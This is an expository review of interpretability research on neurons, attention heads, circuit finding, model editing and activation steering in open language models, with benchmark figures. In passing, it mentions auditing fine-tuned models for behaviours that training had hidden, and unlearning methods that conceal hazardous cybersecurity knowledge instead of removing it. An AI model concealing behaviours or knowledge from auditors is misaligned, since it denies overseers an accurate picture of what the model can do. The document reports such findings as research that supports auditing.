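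Most current models use a gated MLP, in which the activation is the product of two readings of $x$:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

SiLU is close to zero for very negative numbers and close to its input for large positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor can be positive or negative. If the first reading is 3 and the second is −2, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output vector. The same neuron can therefore contribute in two opposite directions, and some researchers count these "poles" separately.

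A researcher can steer with a neuron in two ways. The first is to multiply the neuron's activation, which changes its effect only at tokens where it is already active. The second is to copy the neuron's output vector and add it at every token, whether or not the neuron is active, so that the copy works as an ordinary steering vector.

### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why comparisons with features had made neurons look worse than they are. One such comparison, by Marks and colleagues, had seemed to be strong evidence against neurons because about 1,500 of them accounted for less of the model's behavior than 100 features and error terms.

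One difference is the choice of unit. Earlier work treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as "neurons", instead of the activations $a_i$, each of which the MLP multiplies by its own output vector. A single active neuron can change nearly every entry of the output, so a circuit made of entries has to be large. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function makes a model more likely to align concepts with single activations, because it acts on each one separately. Nothing comparable favours aligning concepts with single entries of the output.

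Arora and colleagues also switched from integrated gradients, the usual method for estimating each unit's effect, to RelP. Integrated gradients averages gradients at several points between two activations. It needed ten backward passes in these experiments and can be noisy in deep models. RelP freezes nonlinear parts of the model, such as the attention weights, at their values for the current input. It then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts by the gradient in this simplified model, which takes one backward pass. They used the simplified model only to choose the neurons and ran the final test on the original model.

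They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the four subject–verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. For each task, they selected units using 300 pairs of prompts, replaced all other units of the same kind with their averages, and measured the logit difference $m$ between the right and wrong verb forms on 40 new pairs. The circuit's score is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

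where $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model, and $\varnothing$ the model with every unit averaged. In an invented example, if these give 4.8, 5 and 1, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula for the model without the circuit, so its ideal value is 0.

Using activations instead of output entries made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With RelP as well, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores, which closed the gap with SAE features. Neurons were also competitive with features in two sizes of Gemma 2. However, the figure of 200 counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units, and the attention layers worked as usual. The behaviour tested, subject-verb agreement, is also simple. Still, the result removes the main numerical reason for expecting neuron circuits to be much larger than feature circuits, and finding neuron circuits requires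 no dictionary.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They read automatically written descriptions of these neurons, chose 23 that seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups with names such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's name. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state.

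A single neuron in layer 23 could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. Choosing 23 neurons out of 257 by hand makes the circuit look tidier than it is, but the steering results are harder to dismiss, because we would not expect a mislabeled group of neurons to change the answer in the way its label predicts.

### What a neuron writes

The companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the prediction in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Its inputs alone look like a mixture of computer security and scripture, but its output is the same in both cases.

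They read a neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in the Transformer Circuits Thread. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in a later vector changes when a number in an earlier one changes slightly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages these tables over many token positions to get one linear map per layer. The lens shows which words a neuron's output vector tends to make the model produce after later layers have processed it. The simpler logit lens that Arad and colleagues used skips those layers.

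Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron that writes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. The lens also expresses everything in words from the vocabulary, so it may miss a contribution that no word captures, such as a record of where a clause began. Ayonrinde and Lindsey add that some token positions supply very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average.

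Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when they were moved to most other layers. This matters because representations seem to change between layers, which would make neurons at different depths hard to compare. It also suggests that a user who steers with a neuron's output vector has some choice of which layer to add it to, although the strength may need to change with the layer.

Facts were harder to isolate, since making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still see how the model recalled it. But patching one neuron at a time would probably miss most of the neurons involved. A neuron can also take part in more than one fact, so removing the "John" neuron to make the model forget the password cracker John the Ripper might also damage its knowledge of the Gospels.

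### Steering with a neuron's output vector

In their second study, Shone and Dunlap used the output vectors of neurons in open models as steering vectors. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activate them, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. The neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, they generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons therefore compared better with trained methods at steering than at detection, as one would expect if a neuron's output is simpler than the set of inputs that activate it.

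A model's neurons amount to a dictionary that needs no separate training, so there is no risk that another training run of the dictionary would have produced different entries. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 neurons, more than three times the number of entries in the larger SAEs that Paulo and Belrose compared. Neurons also let researchers compare two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals, neuron by neuron, which helped an auditor find behaviours that training had hidden. When they applied the same approach to models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

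Successful steering with a neuron's output vector is weaker evidence about the neuron than it may seem. The Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* is an extreme example. It added the output vector of every neuron in the model, one at a time and in both directions, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron in layer 7, it said it was a smallpox virus. But the study began with vectors 1.25 times the residual stream's typical length at the neuron's layer, and went down to half that typical length only if the reply was incoherent. A neuron would rarely, if ever, contribute that much by itself. The replies were also somewhat unstable, as 536 of 580 clear personas came back when the study ran the same prompts in different batches.

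The meaning of a vector can also depend on its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated one. He optimised the vectors to do this, so they show what is possible in a real model, not how a typical neuron behaves. Still, a label that fits a neuron's output vector at ordinary strength may not fit it at ten times that strength.

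### Testing descriptions of neurons

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tested whether short descriptions can predict when neurons are active. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, the experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. Neurons therefore affect the model's predictions mostly when they are strongly active, and the researchers focused on those cases.

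They traced which earlier neurons drove each strong activation and which later neurons used it, and grouped the activations by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one group that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

1. A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
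2. A model predicted the neuron's activation token by token from the description. Substituting these predictions for the real activations, in the range where the neuron is strongly active, undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone.
3. A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

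The first test is fairly easy. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so a judge could recognise a Colorado neuron's passages even if the description said only "American places". Passages about Utah would be a better comparison. The second test is the most informative, because a vague description would give poor predictions and leave the damage in place. The third confirms that the description covers something the neuron responds to strongly, but the neuron may respond to other things too. All three test descriptions of when the neuron is active, so they complement the work of Shone and Dunlap, who concentrated on what neurons write. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

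In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from. Descriptions that work on ordinary documents might fail on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, or on prompts written to defeat its safety training. Researchers most need to explain a model in unfamiliar situations like these.

### Did researchers read too much into superposition?

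Nick Cammarata, a member of the Goodfire team, worked on the early circuits research that helped persuade the field that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he now argues that he and others misread the evidence.

In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found that a car detector in the image network InceptionV1 seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in spare capacity, for later neurons to read out. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron reads that combination. He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. When he trained smaller versions, the neurons became less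 specific, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car, but they didn't start responding to unrelated things.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main use, about 7% have two related uses, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

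These percentages depend on how broadly raters interpret "related". An ingenious rater can link almost any two contexts, so an audit also needs to check how often raters find links in random mixtures. Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis. His evidence from image networks is stronger, because he changed the architecture and the neurons changed as a result.

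Even if each neuron has a single meaning, superposition could survive in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from neurons having several meanings. Each layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons writing to a stream with about 4,000 dimensions. Only about 4,000 directions in that stream can all be at right angles to one another, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap. Researchers can intervene on neurons before their contributions mix, but those who intervene on the stream may still need an SAE to separate the contributions.

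### How few neurons does a model need?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the test to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose, because the models grew faster than the share fell.

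| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The figure for Goodfire's model also depends on which neurons one counts. Besides the experts that the router chooses, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts.

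These numbers are consistent with the circuits of 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the difference between two verb forms, whereas inneratom-ai preserved the model's predictions over whole texts. A researcher with a narrow question may need only a short list of neurons, but a complete account of what a large model does on even one token would have to cover hundreds of thousands, however clear each one is.

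### The evidence for dictionaries

Several studies still favour learned features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic's researchers rated how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer language model were, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata blames small, old models and weak tools for results like this. *David Africa's Shortform* (2026) summarises another claim from Cammarata's essay, that SAEs mostly found copies of existing neurons. That is hard to reconcile with Templeton and colleagues' finding that 82% of features in Claude 3 Sonnet had no closely matching neuron. Their SAE read the residual stream, where a feature can combine the outputs of many neurons that each have a clear meaning, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

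Comparisons with human subjects come from image models. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with learned dictionaries in experiments on human perception, and people found the dictionary features easier to interpret. This is good evidence about which units people can recognise from the images that activate them, but not about which units have clearer effects. People would find a neuron like the one for "John" hard to interpret in such a test, even though its output is simple.

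*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* is harder for defenders of neurons to dismiss because it measured completeness, or how fully an explanation reflects what the network does, as well as interpretability. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons did worse on both measures than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata's account would predict messy neurons in such an old architecture, so a fairer test of his claim would apply both measures to neurons and SAE features in a current language model.

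## Does knowing the location make an intervention more precise?

If a behaviour depends on a few heads, editing only those heads should leave most of the model's other behaviour unchanged, whereas editing a whole layer affects everything that passes through it. This is the main practical argument for locating components before changing a behaviour, although an early test contradicted it. Meng and colleagues relied on a version of this argument when they traced facts to the middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL and then edited facts there.

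### Where a fact is and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already got right. For each fact, they used causal tracing, the patching method of Meng and colleagues, to measure how much of the right answer's probability the MLPs around each layer restored. They then used Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, to make the model output something false, such as that a university in Madrid is in Sweden. ROME changes the weights of one MLP, so the edit is permanent, unlike steering. They repeated the edit at nine layers.

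Tracing a fact to a layer barely helped predict whether an edit there would succeed. The correlation between tracing results and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

Those two percentages make tracing look worse than it is. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other aims, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, so tracing had room to explain more, but it added at most 3.2 percentage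 points. It helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy inputs that causal tracing uses, a task of little practical value.

An edit that succeeds may still be imprecise. To measure this, the researchers used a neighbourhood score, which compares the probability of the new false answer before and after the edit on a prompt about a similar subject:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{|p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}|}{0.5 + |p_{\text{before}} - 0.5|}.$$

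Suppose an edit should move only Paris to Sweden, but it also raises the probability of "Sweden" for Marseille from 0.02 to 0.20. The score is 1 − 0.18/0.98, or about 0.82, where 0.98 is the largest change possible. Tracing was no more useful when the researchers judged edits by this score.

Both results can be true because tracing and editing have different aims. Tracing finds where the unedited model carries a fact. Editing requires a place where a new signal can outweigh the old one, and many layers may work because they all add to the same residual stream. Hase and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and admit that it is puzzling, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. They also point out that tracing helped in a coarser way, by drawing attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better than at other tokens.

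Defenders of locating components reply that causal tracing is the wrong way to do it. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from later ones that turn it into an answer in the required format. Searches based on a component's effect on the output tend to find the later ones. If researchers train only these later components to forget a fact, the model can still give it when asked in another format, and further training can restore the original answer. Editing the components that look up the fact was more robust. This is good evidence that some ways of locating components are more useful than others, but it shows that the resulting edits are harder to undo or evade, not that they have fewer side effects.

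### When a better edit makes up for a worse location

How much a location helps also depends on how good the edit is. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied inference-time intervention (ITI), a 2023 method for making models more truthful. ITI trains a probe on every attention head, selects the heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output. In Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, Wang and Veitch compared 16 heads chosen this way with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the chosen heads produced a much higher score for truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, while editing random heads often had no noticeable effect.

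They then replaced the fixed vectors with trained edits. If $o$ is the combined output of a layer's heads and $W_h$ is the matrix through which head $h$ writes to the residual stream $r$, the edit is

$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h,$$

where $H$ is the set of chosen heads. Training picks $a$, which sets how strongly to intervene on each input, and a direction $b_h$ for each chosen head, so as to make true answers more probable relative to false ones. With these edits, the 16 probe-chosen heads did about as well as training the output weights of all the heads. But the random sets often did just as well. Wang and Veitch even tried 24 heads one at a time, and five of them matched the full training, although none had high probe accuracy.

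This is strong evidence that a successful edit at some heads doesn't make those heads special, but weaker evidence about precision. The main side effect Wang and Veitch measured was informativeness, so editing the random heads could have damaged abilities they did not test. The edits were also less local than they seem, because $a$ reads the outputs of every head in the layer and only the writing is restricted to the edited heads. The located heads were also chosen using probes rather than a causal test.

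### Steering a few heads

Most attempts to improve on ITI still choose heads by correlation. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network for each head that compresses the head's activation into a short sequence of codes and pushes the codes for truthful and untruthful answers apart. They scored each head by how reliably its codes distinguished the two kinds of answer on new examples. They then steered the 48 highest-scoring heads with ITI's vectors, using larger multipliers for higher-scoring heads.

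The largest reported improvement over ITI is 81.5%, on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. ITI had lowered the model's accuracy from 40.2% to 24.5%, while the new method raised it to 44.4%, only 4.2 points above the accuracy without steering. The gain over no steering was larger in Llama2-7B-Chat, where the new method raised accuracy from 28.5% to 37.0% and ITI raised it to 32.8%. Both models also became more informative when they wrote their own answers, so the extra truthfulness did not come from evasive replies.

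Zhan and colleagues varied the number of heads they steered in Llama2-7B-Chat, but didn't compare steering heads with steering whole layers. At a fixed multiplier, accuracy peaked at about 40% with 20 to 30 heads and fell to 17.8% with all 1,024. Each extra head adds another vector, so the total edit grows unless the researcher lowers the strength. The drop may therefore reflect the harm of very large edits rather than a benefit of selecting heads. Steering the heads chosen for truthfulness also improved answers on two other question-answering datasets, but the study has no broad test of unrelated knowledge.

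Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, did compare selected heads with whole layers. They chose heads by the words that the heads promote:

1. They listed words associated with a property, such as "terrible" and "great" for sentiment.
2. They took the directions in the residual stream that the model's final step converts into those words.
3. They tried to rebuild each head's output from at most 50 of these directions, using the same ones for every example.
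4. They kept the heads for which this worked unusually well, with scores more than two standard deviations above the average.

Tallini and colleagues selected 32 to 49 heads, at most about 5% of the total, by measuring what each head writes rather than what a probe can detect in it. Within each head, they also restricted the steering vector to 20 word directions. They found that probes could detect a property in many heads but that few heads wrote it strongly, which may be why ITI made two of their three models more toxic. Their selection is still correlational, because they didn't remove or patch any heads to make it, and later layers may cancel what a head writes.

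The baseline added a difference between average activations at every layer. Intervening on the selected heads had a larger effect than the baseline in eight of nine combinations of model and task, which covered toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy. For example, when Mistral 7B was steered to continue film reviews negatively, the share of positive continuations fell from 63.0% to 25.4% with the baseline and to 0.9% with the selected heads. In the ninth combination, sycophancy in Llama 8B, no method had much effect.

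Neither method lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by more than 0.6 percentage points, partly because the researchers accepted only steering strengths that preserved at least 99% of that accuracy on separate validation questions. Steering did more damage to perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, here from Wikipedia. In the film review example, perplexity rose from 6.8 to 11.6 with the selected heads and only to 6.9 with the baseline. The selected heads also changed the sentiment far more, so we can't tell from this comparison whether they are a more precise place to intervene or just allowed a stronger edit. The pattern was the same in a model with 67 billion parameters.

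Of these three groups, only Stöhr and colleagues chose heads by their causal effect. They ranked heads by patching, then took the smallest set of top heads whose removal left less than a tenth of the model's ability to tell directions apart. The median set had one head in Gemma 3, seven in Ministral 3 and 12 in InternVL3.5. Those heads were necessary but far from sufficient, since preserving half of the ability required leaving at least 71% of all heads intact.

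They steered the necessary heads with a rule that depends on the input:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \langle h - \mu, v\rangle v.$$

Here $\mu$ is the head's average output and $v$ is the direction that separates, say, "left" from "right". The edit amplifies what the head has already computed. Suppose a head's output lies 0.4 from its average towards "left". At the strength used, $\alpha = 2.75$, the edit adds 1.1 in the same direction. If the output lies towards "right", the edit pushes it further towards "right", and if it is near the average, the edit barely changes it.

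Steering the selected heads raised accuracy on questions about directions by 7.9 percentage points in Gemma, 6.5 in Ministral and 1.4 in InternVL. Steering the same number of random heads did not reproduce the gains, which supports the choice of heads. But a fixed vector in the style of ITI had almost no effect, so the gains depended on the type of edit as well as its location.

The side effects were small. On three sets of general questions about images, the average change in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, ranged from +0.1 to −1.9 points. For InternVL, which already answered 96.5% of the direction questions correctly, F1 rose by 2.0 points on those questions and fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points on the others. The researchers compared their method with two others that adjust attention to the image in all heads. These lowered Gemma's F1 by 1.0 to 4.0 points on average, but produced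 much smaller gains and losses in the other models. The researchers did not test steering a whole layer.

Choosing even smaller targets has brought modest gains. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) selects individual activation entries whose values differ consistently between contrasting examples. On Gemma 2 9B, its selection scored 83.96, compared with 83.12 for a rival criterion and 79.08 for random entries. However, an edit confined to one head can still change what information reaches the rest of the model. In *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), steering the queries of attention heads changed which tokens the heads attended to, and this change accounted for the loss of general ability.

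### Whether patching finds the layers where steering works

A patching search could at least save researchers from trying every layer. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, looked for such a link with function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Adding the vector for "name the capital of this country" makes a model do the task without examples. The study covered 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

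Nadaf patched the residual stream one layer at a time between runs that used function vectors from different prompt wordings. For tasks that steering handled well, such as forming plurals, patching at certain layers fully restored performance in most of the six models. For spelling words backwards, where steering mostly failed, patching restored nothing in five of the six. Nadaf reports that the layers with the highest recovery overlap substantially with the best layers for steering, for example layers 12 to 18 in the base Llama 3.1 8B.

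Other results in the same study fit this poorly. In the instruction-tuned Llama, steering worked best for capitals at around layer 5, but recovery peaked between layers 24 and 32. The patched runs already contained function vectors, so the experiment traces the effects of those vectors and may not show where the unsteered model does the task. At best, it supports using patching to find layers where steering works. Nadaf did not measure whether steering at those layers has fewer side effects.

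### Side effects across steering methods

Studies of single methods tend to check only one or two side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader suite, SteerScope, and uses it to test 23 methods in two sizes of Gemma 2. One of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures how clearly a reply expresses the target concept. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the user's instruction, general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, false refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. The other three measure how well a method transfers to other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

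To combine the side effects, the researchers divide the loss on each metric by the metric's range and take the average:

$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}.$$

Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on metric $j$ at steering strength $\alpha$, and $s_j$ is its range. They reverse the sign for metrics on which lower is better. They plot the result over many strengths because a comparison at one strength can favour the method whose developers chose a gentler setting.

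Putting the concept in the prompt performed best. No steering method produced a stronger effect without more side effects, and side effects generally grew with strength. The result does not depend much on weighting the metrics equally. When Yang and colleagues drew a million sets of weights at random, with all combinations equally likely, prompting was unbeaten in more than 99.8% of them. When the weights favoured only a few metrics, it was unbeaten in about 90%.

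Steering methods that train the edit generally did better than those that compute a direction from averages or take one from an SAE. The table shows selected results for English prompts on the smaller model, with each method at its best overall strength. All three measures range from 0 to 2. LoRA fine-tunes a small set of added weights, and PSR is a steering method trained to imitate the effect of a prompt.

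| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Fixed prompt naming the concept | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| PSR at every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| PSR at layer 20 only | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

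FLAS and HyperSteer are the two systems that steer from a description in words. FLAS expresses the concept about as well as LoRA but loses more than twice as much relevance. HyperSteer has about the same effect as PSR at layer 20 and does much less damage, but a fixed prompt does nearly as well and leaves the text more fluent. On prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, HyperSteer kept its effect on the concept, but its loss of fluency rose to 0.45.

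Comparing the two versions of PSR gives the most direct evidence about location. Restricting the edit to one layer weakened its effect and increased its side effects, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for small edits. A small push at every layer may disturb each activation less than one large push. But the single-layer version edited layer 20, the suite's standard choice for such methods, and nobody had located the concepts there. SteerScope includes no method that selects attention heads. The method it includes from *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* selects individual entries, but on the smaller model this improved the combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by less than 0.1.

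Choosing a better location may not prevent all side effects. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering towards certain concepts slightly improved MMLU scores, and that steering in the opposite direction removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. This suggests that the concepts and the abilities MMLU tests are entangled in the model, so changing one changes the other. They cite similar evidence from SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu and colleagues that tests how steering one behaviour affects others across nine aspects of safety. If a model associates two concepts, even a perfectly located edit may change both, just as turning up a feature for opposition to abortion also changed Claude 3 Sonnet's answers about immigration.

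### Comparing edits of equal strength

Most of these comparisons change the size of the effect along with the location, so they cannot separate precision from strength. A fair test would hold the size of the effect constant. For example, a researcher who wanted a model to write formal letters could use patching on half of the prompts to find the heads responsible for formality, then edit four sites separately: those heads, the same number of random heads from the same layers, heads chosen by a probe, and a whole layer. The researcher would adjust each edit until 80% of the letters from the other half of the prompts were formal, then compare the losses in fluency, knowledge and unrelated traits.

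The test should include both a fixed vector and a trained edit at every site, because Wang and Veitch found that training can remove the differences between sites. If editing the located heads caused fewer side effects with both kinds of edit, and for many concepts, that would be strong evidence that locating them helps. If this advantage disappeared with trained edits, researchers might do better to improve the edit than to search for the heads.

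The data from *Locus* allow a rough version of this test. Tallini and colleagues also applied their word directions at every layer, without selecting heads. In four combinations of task and model, the two edits came within one percentage point of each other on the target, the share of toxic replies or positive reviews.

| Task and model | Unsteered perplexity | Every layer: target / MMLU / perplexity | Selected heads: target / MMLU / perplexity |
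|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 1.0% / 61.4% / 10.1 | 2.0% / 62.1% / 8.2 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek 7B | 10.7 | 2.0% / 51.2% / 14.5 | 2.6% / 51.4% / 13.5 |
| Toxicity, Llama 8B | 9.4 | 2.4% / 68.3% / 18.7 | 2.0% / 68.2% / 14.3 |
| Sentiment, Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 0.8% / 62.2% / 7.9 | 0.9% / 62.4% / 11.6 |

For toxicity, editing only the selected heads raised perplexity less than editing every layer in all three models, although editing every layer removed slightly more toxicity in two of them. For sentiment, editing every layer did much less damage for the same effect. MMLU scores barely differed. These four cases leave the main question open, because Tallini and colleagues chose the heads by the words those heads write, not by patching.

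## How reliably does steering produce the intended behaviour?

Steering lets researchers skip the search for heads and neurons, but this is an advantage only if steering works for most of the concepts they care about, on most prompts and in more than one model. The demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet cannot show whether it does, because the researchers picked features they already knew to work. In a fairer test, researchers would first list many concepts, then count both failures and successes.

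### How AxBench scores a reply

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Its concepts come from automatic labels of SAE features, such as "terms related to programming errors and error handling", with 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. For every concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 replies that include the concept, and Gemma's ordinary replies served as the contrast. Methods that need examples learned from both sets of replies.

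In the test, the model answers ten everyday instructions under steering, at 14 different strengths. The researchers pick the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and report the scores on the other five. GPT-4o mini rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept ($C$), how well it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

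$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}},$$

which counts as 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen, who later used the same benchmark, published some rated replies. When a feature for China was turned up, the model answered a question about what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this reply 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction. The ordinary average would be 1, but the benchmark uses the harmonic mean, so the score is 0. This rule is harsh, but it fits what a user wants, since a guide to Beijing is useless to someone visiting Alabama. When a feature for alcohol was turned up, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then added a warning about drinking too much. That reply got 2, 2 and 1, for a score of 3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

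The rule also makes the averages easier to interpret, because a reply without a zero scores at least 1. If a method averages 0.2, at least 80% of its replies must have received a zero.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering compared

The table gives the average scores. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction to mention the concept even where it seems out of place. LoReFT, which modifies activations, and LoRA, which modifies weights, are forms of fine-tuning that train few parameters. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept and trains it both to detect the concept and to make the example replies more likely.

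| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

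Full fine-tuning averaged 0.676, but limited resources meant it was tested on only 20 concepts in the smaller model. At most about one reply in six scored above zero with SAE steering, and at most about one in four with the difference of means. Even prompting failed on at least a tenth of the replies, but it did much better in the larger model, whereas the difference of means and the SAE features hardly improved.

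The performance of some methods depended heavily on the layer. In the larger model, the difference of means scored about half as much at layer 31 as at layer 20. A harder list of concepts for layer 31 is unlikely to explain the drop, because prompting, which doesn't act at any layer, scored almost the same in both sets of results.

A direction that detects a concept well may steer badly. Wu and colleagues measured detection on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored 0.940 for detection, close to the best result, but only 0.098 for steering. They also replaced each labelled SAE feature with the feature that best detected the concept in the training examples. Detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

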